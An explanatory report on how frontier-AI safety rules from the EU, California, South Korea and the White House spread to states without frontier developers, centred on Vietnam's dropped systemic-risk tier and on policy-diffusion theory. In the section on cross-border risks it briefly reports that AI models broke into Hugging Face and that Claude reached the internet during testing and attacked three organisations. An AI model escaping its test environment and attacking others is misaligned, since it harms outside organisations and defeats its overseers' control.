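# How AI safety norms reach states that build no frontier models

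## Frontier-risk rules and the states that did not write them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Only a few companies, the frontier developers, train such models, most of them in the United States or China. Yet many other governments are drafting or passing rules about these models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of civilian AI rules up to July 2026, found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in its sample, and that Brazil and Chile were legislating ahead of several members of the G7 group of rich democracies.

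These governments can copy existing texts from the EU, California, South Korea and the White House. The texts differ a good deal in what they cover and who can enforce them.

### Frontier models and the risks that cross borders

Frontier models are a subset of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but by outside estimates neither has used enough computing power to reach the 10^26 operations that Schwab and colleagues set as the frontier threshold. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion. This count is a crude proxy for capability, but it appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training ends, when nobody can yet test the finished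 model.

Arguments about who should regulate what often depend on the difference between the model layer, which is the model as its developer trains it, and the application layer, which is the products and uses that people build on it. If a bank's customer-service chatbot and a student's coding assistant run on the same model, both inherit any dangerous capabilities it has, though inspecting the chatbot alone would probably not reveal them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but the images can appear wherever the model is available.

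The severe risks that concern lawmakers include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that resist correction or shutdown. Borders do little to contain these risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission then wanted to know whether the breaches had hit any organisation based in the EU. The Commission has legal powers to press for an answer, but a government without such powers would depend on the companies' goodwill to learn whether its own hospitals or banks had been attacked.

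### Why a rule on hiring software is not a frontier-risk rule

A frontier-risk provision is a rule aimed at severe risks that arise from a model's capabilities. Much AI legislation has other aims. The best-known part of the EU AI Act classifies AI systems by their use as minimal, limited, high or unacceptable risk. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) gives tools that sort job applicants' résumés as an example of a high-risk system; credit scoring is another. Such systems will have to keep activity logs and reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements are useful protections for job applicants, but they do not require anyone to find out whether the model underneath the hiring tool could also help someone make a pathogen.

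The EU Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter from its four risk categories, with its own duties and enforcer, although the term "high-risk" can suggest that the most dangerous models belong in that category. A legislature can therefore copy all four categories without adopting any frontier-risk provisions, and the press may still report an "EU-style AI law". Colorado's 2024 AI law also addressed high-risk uses, chiefly algorithmic discrimination, and the state has since repealed it and passed a narrower law.

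Rules can be roughly classified by who owes the duty. If the duty falls on the employer or bank that uses a system, or on the firm that sold it for that purpose, the rule belongs to the application layer. A frontier-risk provision usually applies to the company that trains the model, however its customers use it.

### The source rules in December 2026

**The EU AI Act.** The Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. It adds further duties for the most capable models, which fall into a systemic-risk tier. Article 51 places a model in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that it does once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, though a provider can contest this. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists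 the duties that Article 55 sets for this tier: providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on.

A Code of Practice gives providers a way to show that they meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply and show that it does some other way. The European Commission reports that most providers of the most advanced models have signed.

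The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce a risk. The Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

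The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the frontier-risk rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in general and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The package also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material. The EU's frontier-risk rules are therefore in force, while its high-risk rules, such as those on hiring tools, are not. A state that copies only the high-risk rules is copying rules the EU does not yet apply.

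Whether the Commission has enforced the systemic-risk duties depends on whether requests for information count as enforcement. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers in the systemic-risk tier received additional questions about Article 55. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that over 30 providers received requests. The summer's breaches led to requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office found those documents insufficient.

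By 6 December the Commission had opened no formal proceedings and imposed no fines. Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations of the two companies could open that month or in January, and a Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information". The case may also be difficult because the Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers think the exemption puts the incidents out of the Commission's reach.

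**California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, matters because several of the leading developers have their headquarters in the state. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A model between the two thresholds is presumptively in the EU's systemic-risk tier but outside the Californian law. The law mainly requires large frontier developers to publish their framework for managing catastrophic risk, and developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

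In a comparison discussed by Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues found that the Californian and EU laws differ even in the kinds of harm they name. They also found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. A state that copies these laws faithfully will therefore copy their gaps. California's SB 53 also faces political opposition within the United States, where the White House wants a light national standard and has threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with AI laws it considers onerous.

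**South Korea's Framework Act.** South Korea has no frontier developer by the 10^26 measure, but its AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, contains a frontier-risk provision. Operators of AI systems above a computing threshold, set by decree at 10^26 operations, must identify, assess and mitigate risks over the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. Most of the Act covers other matters, such as support for industry, labels on AI-generated content, and "high-impact" uses like hiring and lending. The penalties are small, with fines capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. The duty is also weaker than the EU's. In a sample that includes South Korea, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models.

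**The White House Accord.** On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should also check it, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole process.

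The Accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". In early December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Another government could adopt the same list of practices, but its head of state could not so easily call the developers together and get their signatures.

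### Adopting states, and how deep adoption goes

An adopting state has no frontier developer and adopts a rule first written elsewhere. These states range from Kenya to Japan. They must all govern models built by companies they "cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it, but they differ in most other respects. The main concern here is the developing states, which are in a weaker position than the wealthy ones included for comparison.

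One reason is that they have had less say in the texts. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European countries, helped to negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI. Five were Latin American and six were high-income. No African state took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, when the treaty was already open for signature. Another reason is that many governments find getting computing power, skills and systems that work in local languages far more pressing than severe risk from AI.

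It helps to separate three depths of adoption:

- **Words in a text.** A law, bill or strategy mentions frontier risks, and perhaps repeats a computing threshold.
- **A body with powers.** Some authority can demand information from a developer, test a model or impose a penalty, and has the staff to do it.
- **Action against a developer.** The authority has used those powers on a company that trains frontier models, and the company has had to respond.

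The EU wrote its rules in 2024 but gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026, and by December it had gone no further than sending companies questions they had to answer. Its AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That may be too few. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Few developing states could spare a fraction of that number to oversee companies on another continent. In the sample of Schwab and colleagues, which includes some rich countries, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find.

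### Learning or mimicry

Outside pressure or the hope of market access may explain why some governments adopt rules about models that nobody in their territory builds. Where neither does, the remaining explanations are learning, in which evidence changes a government's view of a hazard or of what a rule achieves, and mimicry, in which a government adopts a rule because respected or similar states have it, whatever its results.

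When first passed, a law based on an understanding of the hazard and one copied for appearance can look identical, down to the number of operations in the threshold. The difference should show later. A government that has learned something about the hazard has a reason to fund a regulator and to revise the threshold once cheaper training methods make 10^25 operations a poor guide to capability, whereas one that wanted to look modern or responsible has already achieved its aim by passing the law. The copied law may also become outdated because the originals keep changing, as with Colorado's repeal and the EU's new timetable.

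Mimicry can still be useful, because a later government or court can use a statute that was passed for show. But if most adoption is mimicry, a world map of countries with frontier-risk laws will greatly overstate how much frontier development is subject to an enforceable duty.

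## Which frontier-risk rules have been copied so far

No developing state in the mapping by Schwab and colleagues has a law in force that makes frontier developers assess, test or report on their models. Four have bills that would require some of this. Vietnam, which the mapping leaves out, drafted a close copy of the EU's systemic-risk tier in autumn 2025 but removed it before its AI law passed that December. Most of what these states have taken from the EU AI Act comes from its rules on high-risk uses.

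### What the mapping counts

Schwab and colleagues examined nineteen states and territories plus the EU. Seven are in Latin America, Africa or South Asia: Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. Chile is now a high-income country, but it belongs with the others here because its bill has had a similar history. The other twelve are rich: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The researchers chose them for regional spread and partly for the languages the team could read. They warn that the results do not generalise to other countries.

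The mapping drew on a search of official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators in June and July 2026. It did not use news reports or summaries as evidence. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if its provisions responded to risks specific to such models. Any provision on loss of control, or on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically met the second criterion.

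The Council of Europe's AI treaty failed both tests. It is the only binding international treaty on AI, but it covers AI systems in general and mentions neither of those two risks. Eight members of the sample negotiated or signed it, but that gave none of them a duty regarding general-purpose models.

For the 101 documents that passed, the researchers looked for rules in four areas:

- assessment of risks to a whole sector or society;
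- evaluation of models, and verification of what companies claim about them;
- prohibitions, with any means of detecting breaches;
- reporting of serious incidents.

In most AI policy databases, a blank can mean either that a country has no rule or that nobody looked for one. Schwab and colleagues recorded a rule as absent only after they had completed their search and an outside expert had seen the country's results without naming a document they had missed. They recorded 382 provisions and 205 absences. Their report that Nigeria has no duty to report incidents is therefore based on a completed search, though a better search could still prove it wrong.

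The method has some weaknesses. The four areas come partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU was always likely to score well. Anthropic's Claude model helped extract and code about four-fifths of the records, although a researcher checked each one against the original text. The mapping describes what documents require, which may differ from what companies do.

### What the headline numbers mean

Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas. (Schwab and colleagues give fifteen in their conclusion, probably because Germany reaches three areas only if EU law counts as German.) This is weak evidence of broad agreement, because one sentence of guidance for a single industry is enough to cover an area. Only the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one provision in each of the four.

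Binding law contains 85 of the provisions, or 22 percent. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18. The other 41 are spread across the rest of the sample, and half of the sample has none.

Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are in binding law, and only four of those require an evaluation. Two of the four apply to the company that built the model. Of the other two, one assigns the evaluation to the EU's AI Office and the other applies to AI in Brazilian courts.

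Companies may feel obliged to follow guidance that is not legally binding. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores guidance from the central bank risks its licence. But this pressure depends on the company needing a licence or a contract from the body that issues the guidance. A frontier developer in California needs neither from Kenya's government, so the number of binding provisions is probably a fair measure of what most developing states can demand from such a developer.

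### Whether South Korea makes developers evaluate their models

Schwab and colleagues appear to contradict themselves on South Korea. They state in the abstract that no developer outside the EU has a binding duty to evaluate its models, but in the body of the paper they name two binding duties that apply to model developers, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act.

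The conflict is over how weak a duty can be and still count. Article 30, on verification and certification, requires companies that provide high-impact AI to make an effort to have it certified beforehand. Because the duty is in a statute, it can go in the binding column, but a regulator would find it hard to show that a company had made no effort. Article 30 also applies according to how the AI is used, while Article 55 applies according to what the model can do.

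The mapping classifies South Korea's firmer duty, which applies to operators of very large systems, as risk assessment. The abstract is therefore closer to the position in practice, which is that South Korea requires some developers to manage risk but does not clearly require them to run any tests.

South Korea's firmer duty also covers fewer systems than its threshold suggests. A system that crosses the EU's threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the Korean duty applies only if a system crosses the threshold, is state of the art and meets a test of severity. The risks named in the Korean act include harm to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but no catastrophic hazard such as help with weapons.

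South Korea is the only non-EU state in the sample to have written binding duties for developers of general-purpose models.

### Which half of the EU Act travelled

Schwab and colleagues found that, South Korea aside, other jurisdictions had taken up the EU Act's classification of high-risk uses. None had adopted its separate category of general-purpose models by name.

Of the 52 definitions collected, 27 use the term "generative AI" and only eight use "general-purpose AI". Generative AI is easier to define because a drafter can list what it produces (text, images, audio). But a list of outputs doesn't separate a frontier model from a small image generator. Only the EU and South Korea use a measure of the model itself to decide which models a rule covers.

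Rules on the most severe hazards have hardly been copied. Six provisions in the mapping call for assessing, before release, whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Five are in EU documents and the sixth is in a voluntary testing framework from Singapore. All five equivalent provisions on loss of control are from the EU. The sample contains one prohibition concerning CBRN weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities. Elsewhere, duties to assess risk mostly concern fundamental rights and general harm to society, in language that the researchers trace to data protection law.

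Schwab and colleagues do not regard this as a failure. They cite Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, who argues that countries without a frontier developer achieve more by governing how people deploy AI than by trying to constrain the companies that build it. By that argument, these governments have already taken the sensible approach, and it may well be sensible for most of the harms their citizens face today, though not for frontier risk.

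### Developing and rich states compared

Only three of the seven developing states have any binding provisions in the mapping, and none of these provisions requires developers to assess, test or report on their models. Brazil's apply to AI in the courts, synthetic material in election campaigns and certain crimes. Under the rule for courts, judicial bodies must report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours, and corrective measures can follow. No other provision outside EU law has both a deadline for reporting incidents and a consequence.

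Peru has a criminal statute. India has one binding provision, which requires online intermediaries to report certain illegal material or lose their protection from liability. Its other 19 are advice or plans. India's 2025 guidelines recommend human approval before an AI system takes critical actions by itself, and they propose a national database where companies could report AI incidents without fear of a penalty. Kenya, Chile and Nigeria have no binding provisions. South Africa has no provisions at all, because the government withdrew the only candidate, a draft national AI policy, in April 2026.

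The rich states have done little more to bind developers. Twelve of the United Kingdom's 44 provisions are binding, but all twelve are in two statutes, on online safety and on crime, that impose no duty on providers of general-purpose models. None of Japan's 25 provisions is binding. France and Germany are subject to the EU Act but have added no binding rules of their own. Switzerland has only one document in the mapping, which an expert reviewer attributed to reliance on the EU Act's reach beyond the EU's borders.

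The two groups differ more clearly in whether they set up institutions or draft laws. Eleven of the twenty have a public body that evaluates AI, and India is the only developing state among them. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have instead drafted laws with mandatory duties. Schwab and colleagues ask, without answering, whether countries with smaller AI industries tend to have more ambitious regulation. One reason for caution is that introducing a bill takes few resources, whereas an institute needs staff and a budget from the start.

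### Vietnam's systemic-risk tier

Vietnam is the best case for studying what gets copied, because it is possible to compare its drafts with the law it passed.

In June 2025 Vietnam adopted a law on the digital technology industry that included some provisions on AI. Two months later the government asked the science ministry for a separate AI law. The ministry had a draft ready in about a month. Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, described the draft as rushed and said its rules on general-purpose models drew heavily on EU concepts. Public consultation ran from 29 September to 20 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including design requirements for high-risk AI systems*.

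A version dated 10 October, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), shows how close the copy was. It defines systemic risk much as the EU does, as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that can spread at scale through the value chain. Under Article 22, a model could enter the tier in three ways:

- It has high-impact capabilities that significantly affect many systems, sectors or users.
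- Its scale, computing power or range of applications exceeds a threshold set by the government.
- A new National AI Committee designates it.

Providers of these models would have had to evaluate them, manage systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The evaluations would have had to include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Article 55 of the EU Act contains the same four duties in the same order. A provider whose model met either of the first two criteria would have had to notify the authorities before release but, as in the EU, could have argued that the model posed no systemic risk. Open-source models would have been exempt from some of the general duties unless they belonged to the systemic-risk tier, as they are in the EU.

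The drafters left out the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the government would have had to choose its own. They also added any AI developed or used to oppose the Vietnamese state to the list of banned systems.

The tier then disappeared within two months, probably in stages. The government formally submitted the bill with its *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), which the catalogue entry dates to 7 November. The science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented the bill to Vietnam's National Assembly on 21 November, and it still had four levels of risk, from low to unacceptable, according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*.

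Four days later, Dinh (2025) wrote in *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* that a new draft had cut the obligations for general-purpose models. That draft kept the four levels, but the undated version that went to deputies for approval (National Assembly of Vietnam, *Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) had only three and no longer defined general-purpose models or systemic risk. The duties had therefore shrunk by 25 November, and whatever remained of the tier was gone by the time the law passed on 10 December.

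The National Assembly does not seem to have given a reason. The draft that Dinh described also dropped requirements for foreign providers to register and to store data in Vietnam, which suggests that the government wanted to make compliance easier for foreign companies. A systemic-risk tier would have applied almost entirely to them. Or the drafters may simply have wanted a shorter law. Ninh Gia (2025) reported in *Developing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* that the bill went to the Assembly as a flexible framework law.

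The deputies seem to have been concerned with other issues. *The draft Artificial Intelligence Law is to be adjusted* (Nam Anh, 2025) lists the AI fund, the national committee and the protection of vulnerable groups among the areas where they wanted changes. The law passed with 429 of 434 votes (People's Army Newspaper, *N.A. passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence*, 2025).

### What Vietnam enacted

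The final text of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats general-purpose models as something the state should build. Article 16 includes them in the infrastructure that the state will invest in and operate, along with language models for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages. Article 18 makes research on general-purpose models a priority. The October draft had also called for Vietnam to develop its own strategic models, and the final law kept that ambition but dropped the supervision of models built by others.

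Article 12 contains one duty that might still apply to a frontier developer. When a serious incident occurs in an AI system, the system's developers and providers must urgently fix, suspend or recall it and notify the authorities. Anyone who trains all or part of a model and directly controls its data or parameters counts as a developer under the law. If a Vietnamese hospital used a system built on a foreign company's model, and a fault in the model endangered patients, the company could have to report it. That would depend on whether the company's work counted as AI activity "in Vietnam", which is uncertain if it only offers access from abroad.

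This rule is useful, but it applies equally to a frontier model and a simple scheduling tool, and it takes effect only after something has gone wrong. No article requires developers to look for dangerous capabilities in advance.

The government could not easily restore the tier for models with systemic risk by decree. The law leaves much to later decrees, including labelling, fines and the details of risk classification, but it has no such tier for a decree to fill in. The nearest a decree could come is probably under Article 12, which lets the government adjust reporting duties to the severity of an incident and the reach of the system.

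Lawyers still describe Vietnam's AI law as related to the EU AI Act. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* says the law takes many of its concepts from the EU Act. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026) notes similarities but also many differences. The description is fair for high-risk uses, because providers must classify their systems, keep technical records and pass a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into service.

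Vietnam's law took effect on 1 March 2026. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance. Vietnam is due to apply its copy of the EU's high-risk rules before the EU does, because the EU has postponed them.

### Four bills and a criminal law

Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the EU and South Korea, only the bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would require providers to assess risk. None of these bills had passed by 30 July 2026.

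Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 dates from May 2023. The Senate passed a version in December 2024, and the bill has since been with the Chamber of Deputies. It would require providers to assess risks and report serious incidents. Article 42 leaves the reporting deadline to sectoral authorities, which have not yet set one.

Chile's government introduced its AI bill in May 2024. It contains four mandatory evaluation provisions that apply to both providers and deployers. One of two Chilean experts consulted for the mapping said that the government's later substitute text was closely modelled on the EU AI Act, and that universities, companies and civil society groups had opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill, and both experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

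Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill of February 2026 is before the Senate. It would require providers to assess risks, including before release, and have a regulator accredit AI auditors. It would also create an AI Commissioner with enforcement powers. Kenya already has a national AI strategy and a code of practice, neither of which is binding.

**Nigeria.** The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill of November 2025 covers AI among other subjects. It defines generative AI by what it produces. The bill would require providers to assess risks but not to report the results to any authority. Like Kenya's bill, it provides for accredited auditors. The minister would publish a yearly report on compliance.

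Schwab and colleagues write in their discussion that all four bills would require providers to evaluate, to assess systemic risk and to report incidents. Their records support this only for Brazil. They found no reporting duty in Chile or Nigeria, and in Kenya only a promise in its 2025 strategy to set up a reporting channel. The bills are still demanding compared with the rest of the sample, though slightly less than the discussion suggests.

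They also fall short of the EU's systemic-risk tier. None has a computing threshold or any other test of capability, so none distinguishes frontier models from less capable ones. According to the mapping's coding, none would require a developer to check before release whether a model could help with weapons or escape human control. A regulator could perhaps read such hazards into a general duty to assess severe risks, but with little support from the text.

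Peru differs from these four because its rules are in force. Its entry in the mapping is a criminal statute with absolute bans, which punishes people for what they do with AI and does not require developers to assess or test their models. Peru also passed a general AI law in 2023, and later regulations under it classify uses by risk. Neither the law nor the regulations add a tier for the most capable models.

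The table compares these texts, with South Korea's act as a reference point. It lists the status of the four bills as Schwab and colleagues recorded it at the end of July 2026.

| Text | High-risk uses copied | Frontier-risk provisions copied | Binding | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, draft of October 2025 | Yes | Yes, close to the EU's systemic-risk tier | Would have been | No, superseded |
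| Vietnam, law of December 2025 | Yes | No, only a general duty to handle and report incidents | Yes | Since March 2026, with grace periods |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Yes | In part: risk assessment and incident reports by providers, no capability threshold | If passed | No |
| Chile, bill of 2024 | Yes | In part: risk assessment and evaluation, no capability threshold | If passed | No, and stalled |
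| Kenya, bill of 2026 | Yes | In part: risk assessment, including before release, no capability threshold | If passed | No |
| Nigeria, bill of 2025 | Yes | In part: risk assessment and evaluation, no capability threshold | If passed | No |
| Peru, general AI law and criminal statute | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea, Framework Act | Yes, as "high-impact" uses | Yes, risk management above 10^26 operations | Yes | Since January 2026 |

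### Possible exceptions outside the sample

The mapping covers a small minority of the world's states, so a developing country outside it could have a frontier-risk law. That law would count as an exception only if it were in force and placed a duty on the developer because of what its model can do.

Kazakhstan adopted an AI law in November 2025, and it is now in force. Like Vietnam's law, it grades AI systems by level of risk, but that alone does not make it a frontier-risk rule. Vietnam's October draft came closer, and anyone who had checked only that draft would have recorded Vietnam as the first exception. The same mistake is possible with the four pending bills, since any of them could gain or lose a frontier-risk provision in the last weeks before a vote.

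## How to tell learning from mimicry

Vietnam's drafters almost certainly worked from the EU text when they wrote the October 2025 AI bill, but their reasons are much harder to establish. They may have decided that the most capable models were dangerous, or hoped to please foreign investors, or just needed a respectable text within a month. Political scientists have spent decades trying to separate motives like these, mostly by studying other policies, such as smoking bans and pensions.

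### Four ways for a rule to spread

Policy diffusion is the process by which one state's policy choice changes the chance that others choose the same. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of economic and political liberalism, proposed four explanations for it: coercion, competition, learning and emulation, which is another word for mimicry. In its pure form, each would look roughly like this:

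| Mechanism | Who acts | What passes between states | Expected pattern of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A stronger state or an international body sets terms, and a weaker government complies | Threats, money, conditions | Adoption near deadlines, among states that depend on whoever sets the terms |
| Competition | A government that fears losing business to rivals | Trade, investment, customers | Adoption among economic rivals, for as long as the rivals keep their rules |
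| Learning | Officials who study a hazard or a policy's record | Evidence | Adoption after good results or new evidence of harm, often with a delay |
| Mimicry | Officials who want their state to resemble another | A text and the reputation attached to it | Fast adoption after a respected or similar state moves, whatever the results |

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, found all four mechanisms among American cities. They recorded when, between 1975 and 2000, the 675 largest cities restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. They measured each mechanism separately.

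The measure of learning was the share of a state's population already living under the same kind of local rule. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, the odds that another city would adopt the rule rose by 49 percent. The measure of competition was the number of neighbours within ten miles that had no such rule and might attract a city's smokers, taking their size into account. A city with three such neighbours of its own size had 14 percent lower odds of adopting the rule than a city with no neighbours nearby. The measure of imitation was whether the nearest bigger city had the rule. If it did, the smaller city was three times as likely to adopt it in any given year.

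Some state governments barred cities from making their own smoking rules, which cut the odds of a local rule by 94 percent. Developing states usually face the opposite kind of coercion, which is pressure to adopt rules.

Those figures come from estimating each mechanism separately. When Shipan and Volden put all four into one model, the imitation effect shrank by more than half, because much of what had looked like copying the big neighbour was learning from other cities, including that neighbour. The remaining effect was still substantial, with odds roughly 1.6 times as high.

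The effects also faded at different rates. Two years after the other cities had acted, the effect of imitation had fallen by nearly half, while the effects of learning and competition had fallen by less than a quarter. Shipan and Volden had expected this, because a city that wants to look like a leader either copies the leader promptly or finds another way to resemble it, whereas evidence about a policy stays useful for years. They also found that smaller cities learned less from others and imitated more, which they attribute partly to larger cities' bigger and more professional governments. Small states may well resemble small cities in this respect, although learning from each other is probably easier for cities in one country, which share a language and much of their law.

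### Uncertainty and mental shortcuts

An older account from sociology predicts that organisations copy each other most where nobody knows what works. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) attributes the similarity of organisations to three causes: political influence and the need to appear legitimate, standard responses to uncertainty, and professionalisation, since people with the same training tend to bring the same solutions wherever they work.

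The two sociologists had watched consultants at WNET, a large public television station in New York, during severe budget cuts. As Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* recounts, the station depended on government money and felt pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington, so no one had to order it to change. A ministry that hopes for foreign aid might behave the same way, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish its behaviour from mimicry.

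Officials can also try to learn but do it badly. From the late 1980s, nine Latin American countries introduced private pensions inspired by Chile's. Weyland's *Bounded Rationality in Latin-American Pension Reform* traced the decisions of five governments in the region and found three mental shortcuts that psychologists had already documented in experiments.

The first is availability, the tendency to give vivid information too much weight. Helga Salinas, the budget director of Bolivia's finance ministry, had been looking for a way to curb rising pension costs. The answer "clicked" when she heard José Piñera, the father of the Chilean reform, speak at a business conference. A European alternative that might have suited the region got hardly any attention. In El Salvador, a Chilean consultant hired to advise on moderate changes to the existing system went beyond the contract and promoted privatisation.

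Representativeness leads people to read too much into small samples and to assume that every part of a successful whole must be good. Chile's new pension funds had excellent returns at first, and its economy was growing fast, so many officials elsewhere credited the pension reform with the growth. Anchoring then kept them close to the Chilean scheme. Their first drafts often copied it, and later political bargaining mostly changed its administration or reach and left the private funds at its core alone.

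Bolivia, El Salvador and Peru, which had the least expertise of their own, copied the Chilean scheme most closely. Bolivia and El Salvador also had small formal labour markets and underdeveloped capital markets, which gave them particular reason to doubt that the scheme would suit them. Costa Rica and Brazil had more specialists, considered more evidence and departed further from the model. An earlier article, *Theories of Policy Diffusion* (Weyland, 2005), compares mental shortcuts with outside pressure, the search for legitimacy and rational learning as explanations, and finds the shortcuts particularly persuasive.

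This failed learning is easy to confuse with mimicry, since both produce similar laws across a region. But the Latin American officials were trying to solve a real problem and believed, on poor evidence, that the Chilean scheme worked. Better evidence might have changed their minds, but it would have had less effect on a government that only wanted to resemble Chile.

Careful learning may be rare. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, summing up a book of studies on diffusion, concluded that the learning described in economics textbooks requires more information than governments can realistically obtain. They found much stronger evidence for competition and emulation.

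### Why the evidence rarely settles the question

Several governments can adopt the same rule without influencing one another. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare this to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain. The breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 made news in many countries at once, so they could have prompted a cluster of bills that autumn even if no drafter had read another country's text.

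*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) describes a mathematical model in which governments know where a policy stands ideologically but not how well it will work. They choose a policy, may learn something about its benefits, and choose again. In one version they learn only from their own experience, and in the other they also learn from each other's experiments. The two versions produced such similar results that Volden and his colleagues thought much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. Adam followed this up with a computer simulation and also found that researchers who rely on clusters of similar policies can see diffusion where there is none.

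*Qualitative Methods for the Study of Policy Diffusion* (Starke 2013) describes a "twin challenge" of showing that diffusion happened and then identifying the mechanism. Shared wording, such as that between Vietnam's draft and the EU Act, can show that diffusion happened, because two ministries are very unlikely to write the same duties in the same order by chance. It does little to identify the mechanism, since a government might copy a text word for word under any of the four.

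Statistical studies have had little more success telling the mechanisms apart. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012 and found that researchers often used one indicator for different mechanisms. They used geographic closeness to measure learning in ten cases, emulation in eleven and competition in three. Of the 47 uses of an indicator to measure learning, only 18 were based on whether the policy had succeeded elsewhere, which Maggetti and Gilardi regard as essential to any valid measure.

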